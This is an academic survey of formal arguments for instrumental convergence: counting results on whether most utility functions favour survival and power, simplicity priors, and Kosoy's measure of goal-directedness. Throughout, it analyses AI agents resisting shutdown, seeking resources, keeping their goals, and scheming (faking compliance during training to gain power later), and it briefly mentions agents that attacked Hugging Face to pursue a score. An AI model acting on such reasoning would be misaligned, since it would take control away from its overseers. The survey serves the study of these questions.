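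Turner's own example is a larger version of this tree. An agent flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it dies, and its later actions don't affect the screen. If it flips another pixel, it keeps control for the remaining 49 steps. With four pixels, the three domains for the utility function compare as follows:

| What utility depends on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after living | Versions that weakly prefer living | Turner's description of the convergence |
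| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ histories | 4⁴⁹ histories | at least 1/2 | nonexistent |
| Observations | 1 history | 4⁴⁹ histories | all but about 3 in 10³⁰ | strong |
| Long-run average of a reward for each state | 1 final state | 16 final states | at least 16/17 | moderate |

Turner gives the figure of 16 final states. If the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, only eight of the 16 images are possible at the last step, and the bound falls to 8/9. Either way, state-based rewards give a much weaker bound than observation histories, because there are far fewer final states than histories that lead to them.

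With 100 pixels instead of four, fewer than one observation-based version in 10⁹⁸ would strictly prefer dying. Turner describes such odds as worse than those of picking an atom at random from the universe and then picking the same one again. The result also applies to a partial loss of control. If flipping the first of the four pixels limited the agent to two pixels from then on, instead of killing it, all but about 2 versions in 10¹⁵ would still weakly prefer to keep full control.

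Convergence is strongest for observation-history utilities, even though they depend on the whole past. This complicates the view, suggested by both Shah's construction and Byrnes's corrigible agent, that self-preservation comes from caring about states and that caring about trajectories can avoid it. In Turner's example, the convergence disappears when utility can depend on actions. An observation-history utility can still favour dying, for instance by giving 1 to the death history and 0 to everything else, but such functions are a tiny minority of the shuffled versions.

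The result for actions also depends on the robot still issuing commands after it dies. If death ends the history, as shutdown did in the ten-step cauldron example, dying leads to only one action-observation history, while living still leads to four. The bound then returns to 4/5, even though utility depends on actions. So the count depends on how many distinguishable histories each branch contains.

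A critic challenged Turner on this point by imagining a world that contains a tiny log of the agent's actions. Once states include the log, most reward functions over states no longer favour survival, and the critic found it absurd that such a small addition could matter so much. Turner replied that a log which keeps recording the actions of a destroyed agent would be supernatural. The critic then suggested a robot sealed in a box instead, where it could still move but couldn't affect anything outside. Turner accepted that most reward functions wouldn't favour survival in such a world, but expected that the goals people would actually give an agent still would, because those goals aren't random.

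The critic's example makes it hard to treat the count as a measure of danger. Adding a log introduces a vast number of reward functions that nobody would choose, and these outnumber the rest, but it doesn't make any AI system safer.

### Objectives built from features

Turner came to regard unrestricted shuffling as unrealistic for a similar reason. In Pac-Man, players score points by eating dots. Most shuffled versions of that score would reward some situations and not others without following any simple rule. Designers normally reward features of a situation, such as the number of dots eaten, so Turner shuffled the weights on those features instead.

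In one small grid, an agent can go left, where there are two places to stop, or right, where there are three. Shuffling the rewards of individual places guarantees only that at least half of the resulting reward functions favour going right, because the three places on the right contain only one full copy of the pair on the left. Both places on the left are marked with triangles, while those on the right are marked with circles or stars. If the reward depends only on the shape, at least two-thirds of the shuffled reward functions favour going right, because there are two shapes on the right and one on the left.

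Features can also weaken the tendency to favour survival. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there is one feature on each side, so half of the versions favour survival and half favour death, even if shuffling individual states would have given a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival.

The sign of a weight matters too. Turner considers training a system to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the system should learn to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. If all the weights are negative, it should learn to throw its resources away, and it then has no incentive to avoid losing. Moving the weights from one resource to another never makes a negative weight positive. The prediction that such a system will gather resources therefore depends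 on the assumption that its designers reward having them, which is reasonable for StarCraft but comes from knowing what designers want.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow asks a similar question using probabilities. He considers a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could be. Before learning anything about her, we expect the same number for every world and think deviations above and below it are equally likely. Knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another. The worlds are detailed enough to include her choices. Under these assumptions, when Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them would result in her death.

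Biases appear when she has more than two options or will have further choices later. One of them favours acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average of several random numbers, and averages vary less than single numbers do, so a gamble is less likely to come out best (or worst). If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

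√(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability the act gives to world W. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two. Gallow doubts that this has much to do with survival, since a disruptive agent might leave more to chance by living than by dying.

Sia also tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices. Suppose she sees five prizes on five successive days and must take exactly one. If her desires for the five worlds have the same distribution, she has a 1/5 chance of liking the first prize best, and so a 4/5 chance of waiting. These are the same odds as in the small tree, although here the worlds include Sia's choices. The bias remains because taking a prize ends the game, just as the bias returns in the tree when death ends the history.

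But a preference for more choices can conflict with survival. Gallow lets Sia choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives a round, she faces the same choice again. All but one of her plans begin with roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably play.

The third bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, a and b, but can first let someone change her desires so that she will certainly choose a. If she accepts, she gets a with altered desires. If she refuses, she gets either a or b with her present desires, whichever she prefers. If her desires about these three worlds are identically distributed, there is a two-thirds chance that her favourite is one of the two she can reach by refusing.

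This result supports a probabilistic version of premise 3 without assuming that Sia is indifferent to the change itself. It does assume that she judges the change by her present desires, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. Gallow also doesn't claim that the bias holds in every decision. If Sia wants to press the left button as often as possible, and pressing it makes her want to press the right one, then she serves her current goal best by pressing the left button, even though this changes her goal.

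Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. The biases make some choices more likely than others, but they don't make any choice certain. In a single decision with n options, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given option, so with three options the chance is at least 25%.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes, with a utility function drawn at random. The distribution it is drawn from treats all outcomes alike and excludes no range of values, but the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. Tarsney says that an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about everything it could in the other,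 and more.

Survival usually has this advantage over death. A dead agent can't affect what happens, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival is at least as good as death under every utility function and better under some. If the agent could also shift the lottery's probabilities in any direction, it would almost certainly prefer to survive, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

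In this argument, a world that a living agent leaves alone is the same outcome as a world in which the agent is dead. Gallow would count these as different worlds, and Sia might prefer the one in which she is dead. So Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they distinguish outcomes differently. Dreier identified the same problem of how to distinguish outcomes in preferences between pairs of options.

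Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions. Such an agent might be strongly averse to gaining power, so it would no longer be certain to choose power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, and it may still be more likely than not to choose power. His suggestion is plausible when preferences about actions are added to separate preferences about results. It fails for Turner's action-observation utilities. There, the two branches are equally large, and preferences about actions can outweigh or reverse any preference about results.

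Many situations also can't be ranked by power at all. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two kinds of influence:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9.
- It can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the other nine with a probability of 1/12.

An agent that is content with nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth should rule out the one it hates, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent between the other nine should raise the probability of the one it wants, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. We can't say which influence a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem.

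He thinks the theory is more useful for agents that could gain almost total control over what happens, since nearly every utility function would favour such control unless the sacrifice was very large. Convergence predicts much less in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and could deprive an agent of a quiet life it values.

### Assuming that resources help

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reaches a firmer conclusion without counting utility functions. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state. Resources the agent takes from one region let it do more in others.

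Suppose the agent doesn't care about one region, which might be where humans live. By their main theorem, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region if the agent can extract them without any lasting loss and they would let it achieve a strictly better result elsewhere than it could without them. A similar theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region but stands to gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

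They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Destroying a bit yields a unit of energy, which the agent can spend on turning a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two bits in the human region, two 0s elsewhere, and an agent that wants as many 1s elsewhere as possible. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to destroy one of the 0s elsewhere to turn the other into a 1. If it destroys both human bits, it can turn both 0s into 1s.

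Turner points out in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that the conclusion about the vast majority of utility functions depends on an assumption about those functions. The theorem assumes that extra resources make a better outcome possible, whereas the shuffling method counts how many versions of a utility function favour having more options. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can already reach its favourite outcome, because such an agent gains nothing from more resources.

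The model also values each history by its final state, so it leaves out agents that value restraint for its own sake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it handles self-preservation only crudely. They can represent death as a state of some region after which the agent's actions have no effect. The agent would then avoid death if its later actions would lead to a better final state, which is much the same assumption again.

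### From shuffled functions to trained agents

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. Turner has since added a warning to the essays on the pixel example and on features, which treat reward functions as specifying goals. Turner now considers this a serious misconception. In reinforcement learning, the reward affects how strongly each experience changes the system. It need not become the system's goal, as Levine also warns. Even if 4/5 of reward functions make survival optimal, it doesn't follow that 4/5 of trained systems will try to survive.

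Turner and Tadepalli's version can avoid part of this problem by treating a whole training process as a procedure with adjustable settings, such as the weights in the StarCraft reward. If changing the settings in certain ways reliably redirects the resulting behaviour, the counting argument applies, whether or not the settings become the system's goals. But someone would have to show that a real training process responds this way and that developers might plausibly choose the altered settings.

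Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents a dilemma for the counting method. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we believe this, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we think a sensible agent would see little difference between the states of Dreamland, we can't infer what the agent will prefer from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown has the same weakness.

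The dead robot's four commands have the same effect as a small Dreamland because they multiply the histories on the death branch without adding anything most agents would care about. A commenter on Gallow's paper raised a similar objection to the assumption of independent desires, arguing that a real agent would probably value similar worlds similarly.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by shuffling its values. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffled versions that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent that accepts shutdown isn't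 necessarily lucky to have its values, since that depends on how its training produced them.

This is a good objection to treating the versions as equally likely, but it doesn't show that training will produce safe values. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to learn that harming people is worse than being shut down, and argues that language models already understand morality well. For example, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it still refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score by means their developers had not intended.

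## What changes when the simplest fitting utility function is chosen

Shuffling gives a desire for one exact sequence of screens the same weight as a desire for a full cauldron. It seems more natural to give simple utility functions more weight. The standard measure of simplicity is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. A simplicity prior halves an object's probability for each extra bit, so a utility function U with description length K(U) has a weight proportional to

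2^(−K(U)).

Favouring simpler utility functions might seem to rescue the argument for resistance, because Shah's utility function contains a copy of the agent's policy, which can be very long. If short functions get much more weight, perhaps the ones that reward compliance get almost none.

### The constant utility function

The rule "choose the simplest function that fits" is useless if taken literally, because it always picks a constant function. A constant function fits every policy, and its program is about as short as possible.

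So the rule needs a further requirement, similar to that of McGregor and colleagues, that the function score the agent's behaviour strictly higher than the alternatives.

A milder version assumes that the robot picks at random between options of equal utility. Suppose the cauldron robot chooses ten times between pouring and standing still. Under a constant utility function, each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/1,024. A function that ranks the robot's actual sequence above all others gives that sequence a probability of 1, so it is chosen over the constant function if it is less than ten bits longer. After a hundred choices, it is chosen if it is less than a hundred bits longer.

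A commenter on one of Turner's essays ran into this problem when comparing power-seeking functions, which strictly favour keeping options open, with functions that capture what people value. The commenter guessed that the simplest function is at least 20 bits shorter than any that captures what people value, and that rearranging its values to make it power-seeking would add about 15 bits. Some power-seeking function would then be at least five bits shorter than any function that captures what people value. Turner replied that the simplest function is probably a constant, and rearranging a constant function's values changes nothing. The argument would have to start from the simplest function that prefers one option to another.

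### Fits that include a shutdown request

A utility function that fits the agent's whole policy has to cover the histories in which someone asks the agent to shut down. Suppose a robot works until someone asks it to stop, and then stops. One observer might say it wants full cauldrons but, once asked to stop, wants even more to stand still. Another might say it wants never to depart from its routine. If both utility functions reproduce the whole policy, both predict that the robot will stop when asked, so choosing the shorter one changes only how the behaviour is described.

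Someone might instead use simplicity to decide which agents count as maximisers at all, by setting a limit on the length of the fitted function. This wouldn't exclude compliant agents either. The repaired version of Shah's function consists of a program for the policy π and a fixed routine that subtracts a point whenever the agent departs from it. The shortest function that singles out π therefore satisfies

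K(U) ≤ K(π) + c,

where c is the length of the routine. An agent with a short policy always has a short utility function. "Always stand still" is a very short policy, and "work until the light comes on, then stand still" is not much longer. The limit would exclude agents with complicated behaviour, whether or not they comply.

### Fits that have to guess

But if nobody has ever asked the robot to stop, an observer can fit a utility function to only part of its behaviour and must rely on simplicity to predict the rest. Suppose two functions fit everything the robot has done so far. The short one awards a point for each minute in which the cauldron is full. The long one adds a clause that rewards accepting shutdown, which makes it 20 bits longer. The short function then has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times the prior weight of the long one, so the observer should give odds of about a million to one that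 the robot will resist shutdown, if resisting would lead to more full minutes.

Watching the robot work for another year doesn't change these odds, because both functions predict the same pouring. But if someone presses the button and the robot accepts, the short function's prediction was false, and the function is ruled out however large its prior weight was.

Real agents make mistakes, which slows this down a little. Suppose that either kind of robot does the opposite of what its utility function recommends once in every thousand requests. Each acceptance is then 999 times as likely under the long function as under the short one:

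| Acceptances observed | Odds of the short function against the long one |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 1 | about 1,050 to 1 |
| 2 | about 1.05 to 1 |
| 3 | about 1 to 950 |

Seeing an agent accept shutdown three times is enough to overturn a prior of a million to one. Simplicity then favours compliance in new situations too, since "accept shutdown" is presumably shorter than "accept shutdown on these three dates and refuse otherwise".

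However, accepting counts against the short function only if it leaves the robot with less water. If the robot knows that people will retrain any robot that refuses, a function that counts only full minutes may favour stopping during a test so that the robot can fill more cauldrons later. The robot's beliefs then explain why it complies, so the function needs no extra clause. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this possibility in a report on scheming, which is when an AI system fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later.

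### How much a few bits matter

The figure of 20 bits is invented, and it isn't obvious how to measure the real one. Carlsmith makes rough estimates for a related question. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that simplicity favours schemers because almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training that selects for simplicity could produce a schemer with any of many simple goals. A system that really wants to be helpful and honest needs one particular goal, which may be complicated.

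Carlsmith first estimates how much space a concept such as honesty takes up in a neural network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If at most 1% of the parameters represent at least 10,000 concepts of this complexity, each concept takes about a million parameters at most. Leaving honesty out of the system's goal would then save at most a millionth of the network's capacity.

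Even this is too high, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. The relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters needed to turn a concept the system already has into a goal. In a toy model, the system stores its concepts in a database and its goal is a pointer to one of them. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

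The shutdown clause would likewise be long if it had to define a shutdown request in terms of raw camera pixels, and much shorter if the system already had that concept.

Fifty bits is a small share of the network's capacity, but under a simplicity prior that halves a system's probability for each extra bit, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If training selects systems according to such a prior, that difference will matter more than almost anything else. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it does. Training may favour simple goals just because they free up a few parameters for other uses, in which case 50 bits will hardly matter.

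There is some evidence that training has a bias of this kind. Carlsmith mentions experiments in which neural networks with random parameters were more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. Those functions turned a string of binary inputs into a single binary output, and computing such a function is very different from having goals.

A very strong bias towards simplicity would also have odd implications. Suppose the simplest long-term goal, for a system that understands physics, is to maximise the amount of hydrogen. If training selected strongly enough for simplicity, and the path training took made no difference, we should expect systems with that goal even if they were trained only to collect gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and so are most people who describe scheming scenarios, since the goals they imagine usually have some connection to the training.

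Carlsmith also points out that the usual justification for preferring simple theories doesn't carry over to goals. Simple theories are more often right because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Unless some form of moral realism is true, a trained system has no "true goals" to discover, so a preference for simple goals would have to be a side effect of a habit that is useful elsewhere. An observer guessing the goal of an explicit maximiser has a better case for preferring simplicity, because the agent contains a particular function to discover. If an agent is only a fitted maximiser, any two functions that fit its whole policy are equally correct, and the shorter one is just more convenient.

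### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This often matters little, because a program in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it. Description lengths in the two languages therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator. If an object takes a billion bits to describe, a translator of a few thousand bits makes no practical difference. But the result in the shutdown example depended on only 20 bits, so the choice of language could change it.

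Suppose that in language A a utility function ignores shutdown requests unless it contains a clause about accepting them. In language B, every utility function rewards acceptance unless it contains a clause that cancels this. With invented lengths:

| Language | Fill cauldrons and ignore requests | Fill cauldrons and accept requests | Prediction before anyone makes a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
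| A | 30 bits | 50 bits | resists, by a million to one |
| B | 50 bits | 30 bits | accepts, by a million to one |

Switching languages changes no function's length by more than 20 bits, but it reverses the prediction. Kolmogorov's definition gives no reason to prefer language A to language B. A designer who wanted corrigible agents might well use a language like B, with deference built in as the default, even if B may look contrived.

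Carlsmith suspects that people who use these arguments often assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is an objective property that different measures all capture imperfectly. He thinks this view may have some merit, since the measures often agree, but he doesn't want to rely on it. He prefers to count the parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm, which at least measures a resource that training has to manage. This count depends on the network's own encoding instead of an arbitrary programming language, so the number of parameters needed to add a shutdown clause would depend on what the network has already learned.

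The language matters less for prediction than for action. For a method that only predicts its next observation, changing the language changes its error bounds by at most a constant. No such theorem is known for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives simpler environments more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe choices of language that make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also show that a well-known measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over environments weighted by simplicity, is entirely subjective. Another result, similar to Shah's, is that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some.

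These results are about simplicity weights on environments, so they don't directly apply to weights on utility functions, but the partial fit has a similar weakness. Only evidence can correct a prior that depends on an unlucky choice of language, and there is no evidence about how the robot responds to shutdown requests until somebody makes one.

### Whether a simplicity prior overturns the counting results

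Turner compared the odds of a utility function favouring death in the pixel example with the odds of picking the same atom twice from the whole universe. A commenter asked whether this assumed a uniform distribution over utility functions, and whether the results would "go out the window" under a more realistic distribution, such as a Kolmogorov prior.

Shah agreed that the comparison with atoms needs a uniform distribution, though the theorems only count rearranged versions. He thought a simplicity prior would change the numbers but probably not the conclusion. He argued that a program for a rearranged version can be the program for the original plus a short instruction to rearrange its values. If that instruction adds only a small constant number of bits, each of the N rearranged versions that favour survival has nearly as much weight as an original that favours death, and together they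 have far more.

Another commenter objected that the program also has to specify *which* rearrangement to use. If this takes n bits, each new function has 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original. The N new functions together outweigh the original only if n is less than log₂ N, but picking out one of N rearrangements takes about log₂ N bits.

In the pixel example with four pixels, the agent lives in 4⁴⁹ = 2⁹⁸ observation histories and dies in one. For each history, there is a utility function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to all the others. There are 2⁹⁸ of these functions for the living histories, but a typical one needs 98 bits to specify its history, which lowers its weight by a factor of 2⁹⁸. All the typical living functions together therefore weigh about as much as one function without the 98 bits. The death history is easy to describe, because the screen never changes after the agent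 dies. Living may still get more total weight, since some living histories are easy to describe too, such as the one in which the agent turns every pixel white and then flips one pixel back and forth. But the margin now depends on how many such histories there are and on the description language.

Shah accepted that he had left out a term of about log N bits. He then claimed only that power-seeking is at worst a little less probable than the alternative, and said nobody should expect the bound to be tight. The commenter replied that the "small constant" wasn't small either. Shah's program searches for a rearrangement that turns a function favouring death into one favouring survival, instead of storing a list of rearrangements, so it needs a description of how the environment works. Even for a very simple environment, the commenter thought, that description and the checking routine would take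 well over 100 bits, which would reduce the weight by a factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰.

Shah then retracted the claim. He still thought that similar results probably hold in practice, but that the case for them was weaker and the effect probably weaker too. The commenter said only that the proof sketch failed to show that power-seeking functions have much weight. Those functions might still have much weight for some other reason.

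Turner had published a similar argument as a theorem, and it had the same flaw. Let φ be a rearrangement that turns every function that doesn't seek power in some situation into one that does. If P is the total weight of a class of functions under a simplicity prior, then

P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^(−(K(φ) + c)) × P(not power-seeking),

because each rearranged function costs at most K(φ) + c more bits than its original. Turner at first described the penalty as a reasonably small constant that didn't depend on the environment. A later correction explained that the program which finds φ needs a description of the environment, so the bound gets weaker as the environment becomes more complex.

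Even with a penalty of 10 bits, the bound would guarantee power-seeking functions just a thousandth of the weight of the others. Turner thought the true share was much larger, because the proof counts only one rearrangement and ignores every power-seeking function that has a short program of its own. But Turner conceded that power-seeking functions might not be in the majority, since the other functions might be particularly easy to express in some languages.

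The counting results showed no overall preference for survival among utility functions over actions and observations. Turner argued that a simplicity prior wouldn't do much to change this, because a short program can reward any chosen action. For example, a function can give 1 if the agent takes a certain action at a certain step after a certain history, and 0 otherwise. The program for rewarding "flip pixel 1 at step 1", which kills the agent, differs by only one digit from the program for rewarding "flip pixel 2 at step 1". Later steps and longer histories take more bits to specify, but this doesn't systematically favour survival. Unlike Shah's argument, Turner's doesn't need a program that searches for a rearrangement.

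### Whether simple goals tend to be dangerous

In a discussion with Ngo, Turner suggested that power-seeking functions might have most of the weight under a simplicity prior over computable utility functions. Turner reasoned that few simple functions evaluate an entire history of the universe at once. More often, they add up reward over time for something the agent observes. If the agent can earn reward repeatedly, it has a reason to stay in operation and keep earning it.

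Shah made a similar remark in the essay that contains his construction. He would expect an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function must be relatively simple to be represented, and simple utility functions seem especially likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour. This claim doesn't extend to agents whose utility functions are only fitted to their behaviour.

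Both suggestions are plausible for the kinds of goals that people usually write down, but neither comes with a calculation, and it's easy to find short functions that favour the opposite. Suppose the cauldron leaks, so it stays full only while the robot is working, and the robot can either guard its suspend button or leave it alone. Each of these functions counts the minutes in which something is true:

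| One point for each minute in which… | What the function favours |
| --- | --- |
| the cauldron is full | guarding the button |
| the robot pours | guarding the button |
| the robot stands still | leaving the button alone |
| the suspend light is on | getting someone to press the button |

All four add up points over time, as Turner described, and their programs differ only in the feature they count. The last one depends only on observations. An agent that maximised it would have no reason to resist being suspended, though it might guard the light. So a short program with a repeatable source of points doesn't always favour resisting shutdown.

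Turner's two arguments also point to different conclusions. Short programs that reward a single action are as likely to favour dying as living, while those that reward a lasting condition may tend to favour living. Whether survival is favoured overall depends on how much weight each kind of program has. The critic who imagined a world with a tiny log of the agent's actions thought a simplicity prior would favour survival, because most of the weight would go to functions that ignore the log. Turner wasn't sure, because many simple functions reward what the log contains.

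Ngo objected to the whole approach, arguing that the goals a trained system might learn are a very different set from the reward functions someone could write down. He imagined that neural networks turn out to be very good at learning to follow rules and very bad at learning to plan. Systems trained on almost any reward function would then do well without developing the usual instrumental goals, even if most short reward functions made power-seeking optimal. Ngo also thought that reasoning about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that Ngo had been right about this.

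### Ngo's agent that sometimes acts at random

The discussion between Ngo and Turner began with an example of a simple agent with a very complicated utility function. Ngo argued that if a substantial share of an agent's actions are random, any simple utility function an observer proposes will eventually make a false prediction. The longer the agent runs, the more complicated its fitted utility function has to be, although the agent itself stays just as simple.

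For example, suppose the cauldron robot has a fixed rule for when to pour, but in a tenth of all minutes it tosses a coin instead. Half of the tosses agree with the rule, so the robot departs from it in about 5% of minutes. The shortest record of which minutes these were takes about 0.29 bits per minute of operation on average. A utility function that singles out everything the robot did therefore needs about 290 extra bits after a thousand minutes and 2,900 after ten thousand, while the robot's program stays the same length.

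One commenter objected that a random agent can't be simple, since randomness is complicated by definition. Ngo answered that the agent is simple if it can use a source of random numbers, which real machines can approximate easily. A second commenter argued that if the source is outside the agent, a short utility function can refer to its output, for instance by awarding a point whenever the robot does what the coin indicates. If the agent instead contains a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output looks random, the commenter conceded that no utility function with the usual instrumental goals would fit. The bound K(U) ≤ K(π) + c still applies, since the policy includes the generator, but the short function it guarantees just rewards the agent for following its own generator's output.

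Another commenter suggested attaching notes to the agent's actions, such as "this action was generated randomly". A utility function that counts the notes would be about as simple as the agent. The commenter also gave the example of an agent that avoids sin. It would be very hard to specify all the consequences that correspond to the agent being innocent, but "minus the badness of the sins committed" is short if the language already defines sin. A program that acts at random but avoids sins needs the same definition.

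Ngo replied that an observer would need different notes for agents that follow moral rules, agents that choose actions in alphabetical order, and so on. The notes would have to be able to describe every algorithm an agent might be running. He thought it would then be better to reason about the algorithms directly than to talk about utility functions. The commenter agreed that it generally makes sense to disallow such notes, because people worry about agents that choose actions for their expected consequences, and a utility function that can refer to anything no longer distinguishes those agents from others.

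The same commenter pointed out that random behaviour sometimes has a simple explanation. In rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent, choosing at random is the best way to win, so random moves give an observer no reason to reject the hypothesis that the player wants to win. Ngo said that he meant randomness that doesn't serve the agent's goal, and that some other way of exploring is nearly always better than acting at random.

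By the end they agreed that people use "utility maximiser" in two senses. In the first, one starts with a simple utility function and works out what behaviour follows, as in arguments for instrumental convergence. In the second, one starts with some behaviour and works out which utility function fits it, however complicated. The commenter said that every agent is a maximiser in the second sense, but that under a strict standard hardly any physical agent may be one in the first. The commenter also agreed with Ngo that people sometimes switch between the two senses without noticing.

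Ngo expected people to answer his example by describing the agent as maximising a simple function, except that some of its actions are random. For the cauldron robot, this keeps the utility function short and counts the 290 bits as errors. This description is sensible and avoids treating every slip as part of the robot's goal. But once an observer can attribute some of an agent's behaviour to error, there are many ways to divide the behaviour between goals and errors, and the simplest need not be the right one.

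## Measures that compare the complexity of a goal with that of the behaviour

A limit on the length of the fitted utility function doesn't exclude compliant agents, because a short policy always has a short function that fits it. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing the length of the goal with that of the policy instead. A short goal that accounts for a long and complicated policy explains something, but a goal as long as the policy probably just restates it.

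### Kosoy's definition

In Kosoy's setting, a utility function is a discounted sum of rewards, and each reward may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Kosoy points out that every policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior (the agent's initial beliefs about its environment), so this kind of optimality can't distinguish goal-directed policies from others. The utility function can reward following the policy, or the prior can imply that any departure from the policy leads to disaster.

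A natural repair is to require the policy to be much more complex than the utility function U and the prior ζ together. With plain description length, this seemed impossible. The words "the optimal policy for U and ζ" already describe the policy, so

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c,

where c is the length of a general routine for finding optimal policies. A chess program illustrates the problem. Suppose 100 bytes of code can recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes of code can train a neural network to play, and the trained network takes up a billion bytes. The description length of the player is then at most about 50,000 bytes, because one program can train the network and then run it, however long that takes. A program that searches every possible game would be shorter still, perhaps not much longer than the code for recognising checkmate.

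Kosoy therefore included computation in the measure of complexity. A policy's complexity C(π) is a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of the program that builds the agent, the time and memory this program needs, and the time and memory the finished agent needs to act. The sum uses the logarithms of the two times. Trying every string of n bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of 2ⁿ is n, so finding n bits by brute force adds about as much complexity as writing them into the program.

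A policy π then has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which every policy π′ that does as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

The terms are as follows:

- A policy "does as well" as π if it has at least as much expected utility, by the standard of U and given the beliefs ζ.
- C(U) is the complexity of the utility function, including the cost of computing it.
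- ζ₀ is a default prior that gives simpler environments more weight, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far ζ departs from it.
- g is the margin by which even the least complex of the equally good policies exceeds the goal and the beliefs together.

For example, suppose the cauldron robot has the default beliefs, so the divergence is 0. Suppose also that a utility function that gives one point for each minute the cauldron is full has a complexity of 30 bits, and that any policy that keeps the cauldron full as reliably as the robot does has a complexity of at least 500 bits. The robot's score is then at least 470.

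The definition refers to every equally good policy, not only π, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by being needlessly complicated. For example, Ngo's robot doesn't raise its score by tossing coins if the tosses don't help it fill cauldrons, because a robot that doesn't toss coins does at least as well with a shorter policy.

If the utility function and prior stay fixed, a higher score also means better performance. Suppose one robot scores 470 with the 30-bit function and another scores less. Some policy with a complexity below 500 bits does as well as the lower-scoring robot, but no such policy does as well as the higher-scoring one. The lower-scoring robot must therefore get less expected utility.

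### Beliefs, computation and the later versions

Kosoy meant the divergence term to exclude contrived beliefs. It does exclude certainty that any departure from the agent's policy leads to disaster, because the divergence is then infinite. But the divergence can be small if the agent is only nearly certain. Suppose ζ gives ζ₀ a weight of one in a thousand and gives the rest to an environment that punishes every departure. The divergence is then at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even though the description of the punishing environment contains the entire policy. A long list of arbitrary movements could therefore get a high score.

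*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives a revised measure without this weakness. The new measure subtracts the joint description length of the utility function and the programming language that defines the prior, so including a copy of the policy in the beliefs lowers the result by as much as the policy's own description length.

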